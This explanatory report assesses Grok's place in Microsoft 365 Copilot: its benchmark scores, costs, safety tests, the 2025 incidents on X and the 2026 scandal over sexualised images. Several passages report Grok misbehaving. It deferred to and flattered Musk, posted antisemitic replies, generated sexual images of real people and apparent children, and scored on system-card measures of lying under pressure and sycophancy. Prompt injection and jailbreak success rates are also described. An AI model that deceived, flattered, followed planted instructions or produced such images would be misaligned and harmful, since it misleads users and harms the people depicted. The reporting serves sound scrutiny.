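The September score for Grok comes from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. Artificial Analysis published the other two scores when it announced version 4.3 of the index. By the end of October, twelve models from five other developers had scored higher than Grok 4.7. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.

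Grok's August and October scores come from different versions of the index and can't be compared, so they don't show that Grok got worse. But the new tests suit Grok badly. Grok 4.6 had dropped to 31 points by early December, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, while GPT-6 Astra's score rose when the tests changed.

Most of that gap comes from tests that have little to do with Word or Excel. Knowledge work makes up only a quarter of the index, and the rest is coding, science and general questions. Grok 4.6 scored 2.9 percent on one set of scientific research tasks, worth 15 percent of the index. It also trails the leading model on the main office test, which has the same weight, but this lowers its index score by only about two points. A company choosing a model for reports and budgets should therefore look at the office tests separately.

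### Long office projects

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes an office-work test with 91 tasks in four simulated projects, which each last several weeks and together include thousands of source files. Models have to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. AI judges check each model's work against a list of requirements and compare its analysis and presentation with another model's. Artificial Analysis combines the results into a chess-style Elo rating, in which a model gains points by beating others.

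On 3 December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,781. No Grok or GPT model was in the top 15, where the lowest score was 1,653.

Grok 4.7 is probably just below that. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), dated 21 September, listed it at 1,657, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,678 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,487. (That date puts the launch in September, not October as buckleyPLANET reports.) Fable 5.1 has since fallen nine points as Artificial Analysis added models, and a similar fall would put Grok at 1,648. By the usual Elo formula, Sonnet 5.5 would then win about 72 percent of direct comparisons with Grok. Grok would still be well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, though newer GPT models may have closed that gap.

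The judges are versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Artificial Analysis uses a mixed panel to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family. Any that remains can't help Grok, because SpaceXAI has no model on the panel.

A model can have a high rating and still produce work that isn't ready to send. When the test came out in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Models have improved since then, but an Elo rating only ranks them against each other.

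GDPval-AA covers a wider range of jobs. It uses 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work from 44 occupations, and ranks models by blind comparison of their output. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 1,753, second only to Claude Opus 5. It scores 1,661 on the current version. The drop means little because Artificial Analysis has changed the scale, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, scores 1,600 on the new one.

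### Spreadsheets, documents and writing

Surge AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, has the most useful direct comparison because it tested Grok 4.7 and recent versions of GPT and Claude on the same tasks. The scores below, from its *DAYJOB* page in November 2026, are the percentage of each model's work that met Surge AI's standard. All models ran at high effort settings.

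| Type of work | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about professional spreadsheets | 22.3 | 17.1 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 30.3 |
| Finance | 26.5 | 19.5 | 33.5 | 37.3 | 42.5 |
| Healthcare administration and clinical work | 27.6 | 7.2 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 48.3 |
| Tax | 5.0 | not listed | 4.0 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads in every row. Grok matches the two strongest GPT models on spreadsheets and tax but is clearly behind them in finance. It beats GPT-6 Sol, which Microsoft was adding to Copilot in late September, in all three comparisons. A Copilot user could therefore get better work from Grok than from GPT, depending on which versions Microsoft runs.

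Performance also depends on the version of Grok, and Microsoft hasn't disclosed which one Copilot uses. Grok 4.6 scored 21 on the finance tasks and 14.8 on the healthcare tasks, about half of Grok 4.7's healthcare score.

Grok 4.7 also did well at following company rules. Surge AI gave models a 100-page handbook and a set of business tools, and Grok completed 44 percent of the tasks correctly, compared with 52.3 percent for Opus 5.5. The six models Surge AI lists for this test don't include a GPT model.

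Grok looks weak on long documents, although the evidence comes from Grok 4.6. In GDP.pdf, another Surge AI test, models answer 100 questions based on 4,592 pages of professional PDFs. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 4 September that Grok 4.6 passed 17.2 percent, compared with 33.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 28.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

These numbers are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question has about 13 criteria, and an answer that misses one fails. A model that met each criterion 90 percent of the time would pass only about a quarter of the questions. Many of the failed answers may be mostly right, but the user still has to find the errors.

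Surge AI had professional writers judge the models' creative, business and everyday writing. Grok 4.6 scored 983, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,057 and Claude Opus 5 at 1,047. Grok 4.1 Fast, the version in Copilot Studio, scored 916. There is much less evidence about slides. AA-Briefcase includes presentations, but its headline rating combines them with every other type of file.

### How often the models invent facts

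AA-Omniscience consists of 3,000 factual questions, which models answer without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that weren't fully correct. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know something, rather than admitting it.

Grok 4.6 answered 46 percent of the questions correctly and about 21 percent incorrectly, and it declined to answer or gave a partial answer on the rest. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was about 40 percent. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives a net score of about 25. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46 on 1 November, so both were considerably more reliable on this test. Artificial Analysis gives no figure for Grok 4.7 on its page about Grok 4.6, and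 its summary of the leaders includes no GPT model.

OpenAI publishes its own hallucination rates, but they come from a different test. Fortune (2026) found that on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI changed the model's rate in its announcement from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and kept revising it afterwards. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give its best estimate. The 2 percent is not comparable with Grok's 40 percent, because OpenAI's figure is not a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

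In Copilot, grounding should prevent some invented facts, since the answer is often in the open document. Other errors, such as taking a figure from the wrong row, then matter more. AA-AnalystAgent comes closer to testing for these, with 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents. A model must answer a question correctly five times in a row to get credit, and Grok 4.6 did this on 41.3 percent of the questions. If every question were equally hard, a model that was right 84 percent of the time would score about the same. A single good answer in Excel is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be good.

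### What a 30-page document costs

Artificial Analysis equates Grok's 500,000-token context window with about 750 A4 pages, or roughly 670 tokens a page. At that rate, a 30-page report is about 20,000 tokens, and a 1,000-token summary is about a page and a half.

The table uses list prices from SpaceXAI's September launch page, except for Claude Opus 5, whose price Artificial Analysis gave in August. Copilot has since added newer GPT and Claude models, whose prices may differ.

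| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Reading 30 pages | Writing the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | $2 and $6 | 4.0 cents | 0.6 cents | 4.6 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 and $20 | 8.0 cents | 2.0 cents | 10.0 cents |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 and $25 | 10.0 cents | 2.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | 20.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 25.0 cents |

Developers also charge the output price for the tokens a model uses while reasoning. With 5,000 reasoning tokens, the summary would cost 7.6 cents with Grok and 50 cents with Fable 5.1.

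Grok's low token prices may make it cheaper for short requests, but on long tasks the number of tokens a model uses can matter more than the price of each one. On the October leaderboard, Grok 4.7 cost $6.18 per task to reach its 35 points. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score at its lowest setting for $0.98 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so for $0.16. SpaceXAI advertises Grok 4.7 as "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models", but neither claim holds against these newer competitors. At their highest settings, Grok produced 88 tokens per second, GPT-6.1 Sol 81 and Claude Opus 5.5 97.

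A company with ordinary Copilot licences would not save money by using Grok. Suppose an employee summarises ten such reports on each of 21 working days. At list prices, that costs $9.66 with Grok, $21 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $52.50 with Fable 5.1, but the employer pays the same licence fee, $30 at list price, whichever model is used. Microsoft keeps the difference if the prices it pays for the models follow a similar pattern. Customers would gain only if Microsoft passed the saving on, for example through a cheaper licence.

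Developers who buy a model through Foundry pay by the token, so they do benefit from lower token prices. buckleyPLANET lists Grok 4.1 Fast on Foundry at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 30-page summary costs less than half a cent.

### Musk's "10 times better"

Musk's remark about his own spreadsheets and presentations can't be tested because he didn't say what he was comparing them with. If he meant files he makes without AI, a large improvement is possible, but GPT or Claude might produce the same improvement.

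If he meant that Grok is ten times better than GPT as a model, the evidence is against him. On professional spreadsheets, Grok 4.7 scored 22.3 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 22 percent. The closest result to a tenfold lead comes from SpaceXAI's own launch table, where Grok 4.7 scored 19.6 percent on a set of legal tasks, almost eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.5 percent. But SpaceXAI chose the tests and compared Grok with GPT-5.6 Sol when GPT-6 Astra was already out. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat Grok on the clinical questions in the same table.

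In August, Musk had also predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). He was wrong, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale then and it beat Grok 4.7 on the clinical questions.

### How an organisation could run its own test

A company with access to the preview can learn more by testing the models on its own files than from any of these benchmarks. Thirty tasks would be enough for a first trial, ideally real jobs that someone has already done well, so that the company can compare the results with the finished work.

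1. Choose ten tasks each for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and write one prompt for each. Leave out files that the company would not want to send to SpaceXAI.
2. Before anyone runs a prompt, write down what a correct result must contain, such as the right total or the three risks named in a report.
3. Run every prompt with GPT, Claude and Grok, each time on a fresh copy of the file. Select the model by hand and check the menu before each run, because Excel goes back to its default when it closes.
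4. Run ten of the tasks twice more with each model to see how much the results vary. This makes 150 files in total.
5. Have someone who won't be grading replace the model names with random codes and shuffle the files.
6. Grade each file for errors, and record how many minutes it takes to make the file usable. An error is serious if it would mislead someone who acted on it, like an invented figure or a wrong total. An ugly chart is a minor one.

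At five minutes per file, the grading takes about 12 hours. A second person should grade a sample independently, since two people may disagree about what counts as serious. Running the 30 prompts once on Auto would also be worthwhile, since most employees will use that setting.

With only 30 tasks, a small difference could easily be due to chance. If Grok beats GPT on 18 tasks and loses on 12, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 36 percent of the time. At 21 to 9 the figure is about 4 percent, and the company can start to take the result seriously. It should finish all the runs within a few days and keep the tasks to rerun later, because Microsoft can change the model behind a menu entry without renaming it.

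## How safe is Grok's text output, and what has Microsoft done about it?

Grok refuses almost all plainly harmful requests in its developer's own tests, and Copilot mostly lacks the conditions that led to Grok's worst text failures on X. There is much less evidence about subtler problems, such as political slant or a habit of agreeing with the user. Microsoft says it reviews models for safety before customers get them, but it doesn't appear to have published any results for Grok.

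### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary. The phrase refers to the false claim that there is a campaign to exterminate white South Africans. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims.

xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

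If that account is right, the fault lay in the prompt and in xAI's control over who could edit it. The timing supports this, because a bias in the model itself would be unlikely to appear everywhere one morning and vanish soon afterwards. It was also the second such case in three months. In February, xAI blamed an employee for a prompt instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

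### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. According to buckleyPLANET, xAI deleted posts, temporarily disabled the bot and revised its system prompts.

A few days later, xAI explained that a code update had restored old instructions for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore answered extremist posts with extremist replies. xAI said the update was independent of the underlying language model.

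The instructions and the posts on X triggered the failure, which explains its timing, but the model was also part of the problem. Neither instruction told Grok to praise Hitler, and a better-trained model could have matched a rude tone without doing so. Musk came close to admitting this when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI released Grok 4 the next day. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described how the new model searched for Musk's views when users asked about contested subjects. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and then looked up what Musk or the company had said. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* instead treats the weighing of X posts, including Musk's, as part of Grok 4's design. On either account, the model had more to do with this than with the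 "white genocide" replies, since xAI didn't blame a stray instruction.

xAI changed the system prompt to stop the searches. In November 2025, however, Grok was praising Musk in absurd terms on X, for example by ranking him above star athletes for fitness. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to provoke such answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often it happened, but the fix in July had evidently not removed every sign of deference to him.

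### Which causes could recur in Copilot

| Behaviour | Main cause | Could it recur in Copilot? |
|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies | Someone changed the system prompt | Unlikely in the same way, because Microsoft writes Copilot's prompt |
| Antisemitic posts | Bad instructions, hostile X posts and a compliant model | Unlikely, though files can also contain hostile text |
| Searching for Musk's opinions | The model's own reasoning, with X search available | Grok has no announced X search in Copilot, but a learned leaning could remain |

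A SpaceXAI employee can't edit Microsoft's system prompt the way someone edited the X bot's, but SpaceXAI might add its own instructions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed safety prompt that the company added to requests from outside developers. If SpaceXAI does the same for Copilot, it could change that prompt without Microsoft noticing. Microsoft hasn't described any such added prompt in Copilot.

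Grok also has no feed of X posts to imitate, as it did in July 2025. But a personnel officer might still ask it to summarise 400 anonymous staff comments, some of them racist, and it would have to report them without adopting their tone. Microsoft's instructions should help because they call for professional answers, the opposite of what xAI's old instructions encouraged.

Files can also contain instructions that the user never sees. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants these instructions in a document or email, hoping the model will follow them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time in AgentDojo, a test in which models use tools to carry out tasks. That figure is not an estimate for Word, because Copilot has its own checks. For a company that receives many files from outsiders, prompt injection matters more than Grok's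 behaviour on X. GPT and Claude face the same kind of attack. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 has no prompt injection test.

### How Microsoft released Grok 4

Microsoft announced Grok 3 for its cloud just five days after the "white genocide" replies began, but it was more careful with Grok 4. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* reported that the company planned a preview for only "a handful of customers" while it made sure the model was ready for businesses. Microsoft would not have a named spokesperson comment, so this account of its motives comes from unnamed sources.

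Grok 4 became more widely available in Foundry on 29 September, almost 12 weeks after xAI released it. The small preview is better evidence that Microsoft was worried than the delay, which is weak evidence on its own because Grok 3 also took about three months to reach Microsoft's catalogue.

The Foundry team said at the time that Microsoft and xAI had worked closely on responsible design over the previous month. The team had also run safety tests and compliance checks on Grok 4, according to a statement quoted by the Polish technology site CentrumXP. Microsoft turned on Azure AI Content Safety by default. This filter looks for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content.

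Microsoft told customers that it had tested Grok 4, but not how well the model did. Its statement contains no scores, test names or description of what Microsoft changed as a result. It doesn't support a conclusion as strong as CentrumXP's, which was that Microsoft had taught Grok responsibility where Musk had failed.

### What Microsoft said about its review in September 2026

The announcement for Word, Excel and PowerPoint was no more specific and described only Microsoft's general review procedure. DoNews' *微软在Microsoft 365 Copilot中引入xAI Grok模型* (2026) reports that Microsoft stressed it had completed a security and responsible-AI review of Grok. This is probably true, because the general procedure would require one. But the article carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, so it is weak evidence of anything beyond Microsoft's general statement.

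Microsoft hasn't published the system prompt Grok uses in Copilot or said whether Grok gets stricter instructions than GPT or Claude. It also hasn't said whether Copilot uses the same filter settings as Foundry.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) explains how the company governs AI, and Microsoft's application card for Copilot covers the product's capabilities, intended uses and limitations. Both documents are general. A buyer deciding whether to enable Grok would need more specific information, such as the share of test requests for which each model produced hateful text with Copilot's safeguards in place.

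Two days after the Grok announcement, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for AI models. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code would bar them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. It applies to Microsoft's in-house models, not Grok. Microsoft can train its own MAI models to follow such rules, but with Grok it mostly has to rely on SpaceXAI's training and add instructions and filters around the model.

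### SpaceXAI's own safety tests

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (also called a model card), the report in which developers usually describe their safety tests. Nolan relayed criticism of this from a researcher at Anthropic, a competitor. The criticism was fair, because xAI said it had tested the model but outsiders couldn't check how. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

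The company has since become more open. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out the same day as the model, a month before the Copilot preview. The percentages below show how often each version failed, so lower is better.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Giving in to a standard set of jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
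| Giving in on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failing to respond properly to self-harm and crisis messages | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Dropping a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one | 0.01% | 0.04% |

A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's refusals. Grok 4.6 resisted the standard set of jailbreaks much better than Grok 4.5, but it did worse on four of the six tests. Its failure rates are still low, and most of the prompts were deliberately harmful or misleading, so ordinary office requests should cause far fewer failures.

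SpaceXAI ran most of these safety tests itself. Five days after the release, it corrected four of the results, including those for self-harm and lying. Correcting errors in public is good practice, but the errors are also a reason to want outside tests.

The dishonesty rates also can't be compared with older ones. xAI reported 43 percent for Grok 4 and 27 percent for Grok 4.20. SpaceXAI then stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, which must account for part of the drop to 1.90 percent, but the card doesn't show how much.

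The card has no separate result for hate speech or political slant, the problems that made Grok notorious in 2025. SpaceXAI may have included hateful requests among the harmful ones it tested, but a single overall rate can look good even if Grok does badly in one category. Some of Grok's worst posts in July 2025 were also replies to users who hadn't asked for anything hateful, and a refusal test doesn't measure that kind of failure.

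Copilot may also be using a later version. SpaceXAI introduced Grok 4.7 on 21 September with what it called an "entirely new safeguard stack". It said the model was the strongest it had tested on refusals and jailbreak resistance, but gave no overall refusal rate on the launch page.

SpaceXAI also has a safety framework for handling serious risks when it develops and releases models. The company updated the framework in December 2025, stating that it complied with California's law on advanced AI models (xAI, 2025), and issued a newer version in June 2026. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction. It mainly addresses severe harm, including catastrophes, so it offers little reassurance to someone worried about bias in a briefing paper.

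Tests of a model's answers also miss faults in the software around it. According to the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, SpaceXAI's coding tool, Grok Build, could upload the entire folder it was run in to the company's cloud storage. One user reported that it had uploaded their documents, photos and a password database. SpaceXAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete the uploaded data. Copilot doesn't use Grok Build, but SpaceXAI now receives text from Copilot customers.

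### Independent ratings

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok "Unacceptable" in January. The organisation, which reviews technology for families, tested the mobile app, the website and the @grok account on X. It criticised safety failures, poor age verification and failing content moderation.

The rating is a good reason to keep children away from the consumer app. It is much weaker evidence about Copilot, which runs Grok under different instructions and is sold to organisations. The rating also covers features such as AI companions and image generation, which Microsoft hasn't announced for Grok in Copilot.

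Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) rates how much AI developers disclose. In its December 2025 index, xAI scored 14 out of 100, tied for last with the image company Midjourney. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* shows the scoring for each item. For example, xAI got no point for explaining which of its products' usage data it trained on. A low score means that outsiders have less information for judging a model's safety, not that the model is unsafe. Microsoft has said nothing about its own tests, which adds to that problem.

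### Political slant and agreement with the user

Grok showed little political slant in the best-known comparison, despite its reputation. In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair requested the same kind of work from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Anthropic then used a Claude model to grade whether the two answers were equally helpful. Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness, compared with 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 89 percent for GPT-5.

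Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter Grok, which makes the result more believable. But the model tested is more than a year old, and the test measures whether Grok helps both sides equally. A model could do that and still lean one way when a user asks a neutral question.

The New York Times tested Grok for such leanings in 2025 with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July 2025, after xAI's updates, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while some others, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. The test shows how quickly a developer can shift a model's answers, but Copilot customers can't use it to determine Grok's current leanings.

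A tendency to tell users what they want to hear may matter more at work. For its Grok 4.20 card, xAI took questions from real conversations and asked each one twice, with the user expressing opposite beliefs. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35 percent of the pairs, compared with 36 percent for Grok 4. A manager who calls a project a success could get a kinder summary of the same figures than a colleague who calls it a failure.

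The near-zero result for Grok 4.6 doesn't show that SpaceXAI has solved this, because the test used questions with a correct answer and the card leaves out the paired conversations. No one seems to have published a count of how often recent versions defer to Musk's opinions.

### How far a system prompt and filters can help

The incidents of 2025 show that a system prompt strongly affects Grok's behavior. In July, a few lines of the prompt were enough to make it abusive, and xAI could stop the abuse by removing them.

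Later versions may be even easier to steer. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32 percent of scenarios when the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 20 percent for Grok 4.1 and 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI described this as a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts more closely. That training should mostly be an advantage in Word, where Microsoft writes the prompt, but it is riskier in Copilot Studio, where organisations write their own agents' instructions and a careless line could do more damage.

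Filters instead block requests or answers that appear to belong to a forbidden category. xAI wrote in its card for Grok 4 Fast that its safeguards removed "a majority of the risk". xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material among the topics that the filters reject. SpaceXAI lists similar topics for Grok 4.6 and says the filters run only "on some deployment surfaces". It doesn't say whether Copilot is one of them.

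Microsoft's own filter covers hate speech, so it would probably have caught much of what Grok posted in July 2025, but it is far less useful against slant. If Grok wrote a briefing on electric-car subsidies that left out the main argument against Musk's position, every sentence could be polite and accurate, so a hate-speech filter would have nothing to block. A system prompt can be used to tell Grok to be balanced, but Grok's praise for Musk in November 2025 shows that such corrections don't always last.

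A company that uses Copilot for policy papers, press statements or performance reviews can check for slant when it runs its own blind trial of the models. It could add ten pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing only in the opinion the user expresses. A few of the pairs could be about Musk's companies or their competitors.

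## What happened with Grok's nonconsensual sexual images?

In the last days of 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok's public account posted the results. Within nine days it had posted an estimated 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women. xAI tightened its limits twice in January 2026, but journalists kept finding gaps. By early December the main regulators had still not decided their cases, and two US states had just sued. The images came from X and from xAI's app and website, not from Copilot.

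### How the images spread on X

Fortune (2026) traces the scandal back to Grok Imagine, the image generator xAI launched in 2025. The generator had a "spicy mode" for suggestive material, which TechSpot dates to August. Common Sense Media found that people had been using Grok's account on X to make sexually explicit deepfakes of real people since that summer.

On 29 December, according to Holyrood, xAI gave X users a new way to edit photographs with Grok. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest surged after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini two days later. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. Musk's post probably contributed to the increase, but the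 feature was only two days old, so these totals don't show how much of it came from his post rather than the launch.

Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, but many were ordinary users. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a 23-year-old student who found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to sexualise a picture of her with her boyfriend. She and her friends reported the images to X but got no response.

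Musk's companies were slow to treat this as an emergency. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk first laughed at the images and praised X's user growth. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. The same day, Britain's technology minister demanded urgent action. Officials in France, India, Malaysia and Brazil were already calling for investigations.

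### Why it was so easy and so public

Software for undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok, but users had to find it and then find somewhere to share the results. On X, anyone could reply to another person's photograph with a request, for free and without that person's consent, and Grok posted the altered picture publicly, where the victim could see it. A costume performer told Bloomberg that neither refusing consent in a public post nor blocking Grok's account had stopped the edits.

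xAI also gave Grok looser rules than its competitors gave their chatbots. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to produce nude images but agreed to show people from photographs in revealing clothes. That rule let through a very large number of requests that were plainly meant to humiliate someone. When Bloomberg's reporters tested ChatGPT, it refused to change a real person's clothing into sexualised attire.

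Virginia's attorney general, in one of the two state lawsuits, also blames the written instructions that xAI gave Grok. According to the complaint, as quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. xAI published these instructions itself, so a court can easily check the wording, but it will be harder to establish how many images resulted from it.

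The safety team responsible for preventing such harm had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report based on internal documents (cited in Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). One outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

### How many images Grok made

Four groups counted Grok's images of sexualised or scantily dressed people, but none required proof that the person had not consented. Their totals therefore include some pictures of consenting adults, and possibly of people who don't exist.

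| Who counted | Period | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images the Grok account posted to X | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53 percent |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million |
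| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images chosen at random | Sexual positions, revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or sexual fluids | 65 percent, or about 3 million |

Oh's hourly figure became the best known, but it covers a single day and is hard to reconcile with the other data. Oh also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applied on the same day, Grok was posting about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, whereas the Times data give an average of about 20,000. Either Grok posted unusually few images that day or Oh's count missed many of them, so the hourly figure may be too low, even though Oh's 85 percent share is the highest in any of the four analyses.

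Bloomberg compared Oh's count with those for five other leading websites for such images, which averaged 79 new images an hour. TechSpot takes this to mean 79 for all five together. Even if each site produced 79, X's figure would still be 17 times their total. The comparison makes the other sites look slightly better than it should, because the count for X included suggestive pictures as well as pictures of people undressed.

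The Times and CCDH give similar totals for the images Grok posted, about 4.4 million in nine days and 4.6 million in eleven, respectively. They differ mainly on how many were sexual. The Times counted only sexual images of women. It used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection. CCDH also counted sexual images of men and children, and its definition of a sexual image could include an ordinary beach picture.

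The Times estimate is the safer minimum, and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) provides some support for it. In that report, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which works out to about 43 percent of all images. This is close to the Times's 41 percent, although AI Forensics used a different sample and definition.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexualized images in a sample of 20,000. By the usual formula, the sampling error in CCDH's total is only about 30,000 images either way, but classification errors could matter much more. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge the images, according to Red Hot Cyber, while a spokesperson told South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm* that the sample was "manually reviewed".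 Both can be true if staff checked the model's results, but it isn't clear whether they looked at all 20,000.

Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust CCDH because of this dispute can use the Times estimate, which doesn't depend on CCDH's sample.

### Images of children and Musk's denial

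CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000 from them. That figure is the middle of a range, though Vergnolle and others have since repeated it as a minimum. Because the estimate rests on only 101 cases, the total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 from chance alone.

Age is also hard to judge from a picture. If the reviewers had mistaken an adult for a child in one of every thousand images, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. They could also have missed teenagers who looked older. The estimate leaves out about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which CCDH counted separately. AI Forensics reported that 2 percent of its images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that group includes 18-year-olds and images that weren't sexual, so it can't be used to check CCDH's number.

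On 14 January, a week before CCDH published, Musk wrote on X that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" generated by Grok, adding, "Literally zero." His denial covered only nude images he knew about, not pictures of children in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses, which CCDH counted and which can also be illegal. Musk's denial and CCDH's finding can therefore both be true.

Futurism, citing WIRED, separately reports that in early January the website version of Grok was generating extremely graphic sexual imagery, including of apparent children. This is harder to reconcile with "zero" because, if the report is right, such images existed when Musk wrote his post, whether or not he knew of them.

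X was slow to remove the images of children. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 that CCDH had found were still public, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### What xAI changed and whether it worked

Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a 2 January post from Grok's own account read, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Text from a chatbot is a poor substitute for a company statement, and large numbers of the images continued to appear for days. Musk meanwhile held users responsible, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

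X imposed the first real restriction on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, when it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. But subscribers could still have Grok undress people. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers could still edit pictures too, and the website remained free. Virginia said in its complaint that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

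On 14 January X went further, announcing that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the block on editing photographs applied worldwide, but the block on generating new images applied only where such images are illegal.

About a week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis but still showed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule also did not cover Grok's app and website, where people could continue to make sexual images in private. The restrictions therefore stopped much of the public abuse but did less about private use, which outsiders can't count.

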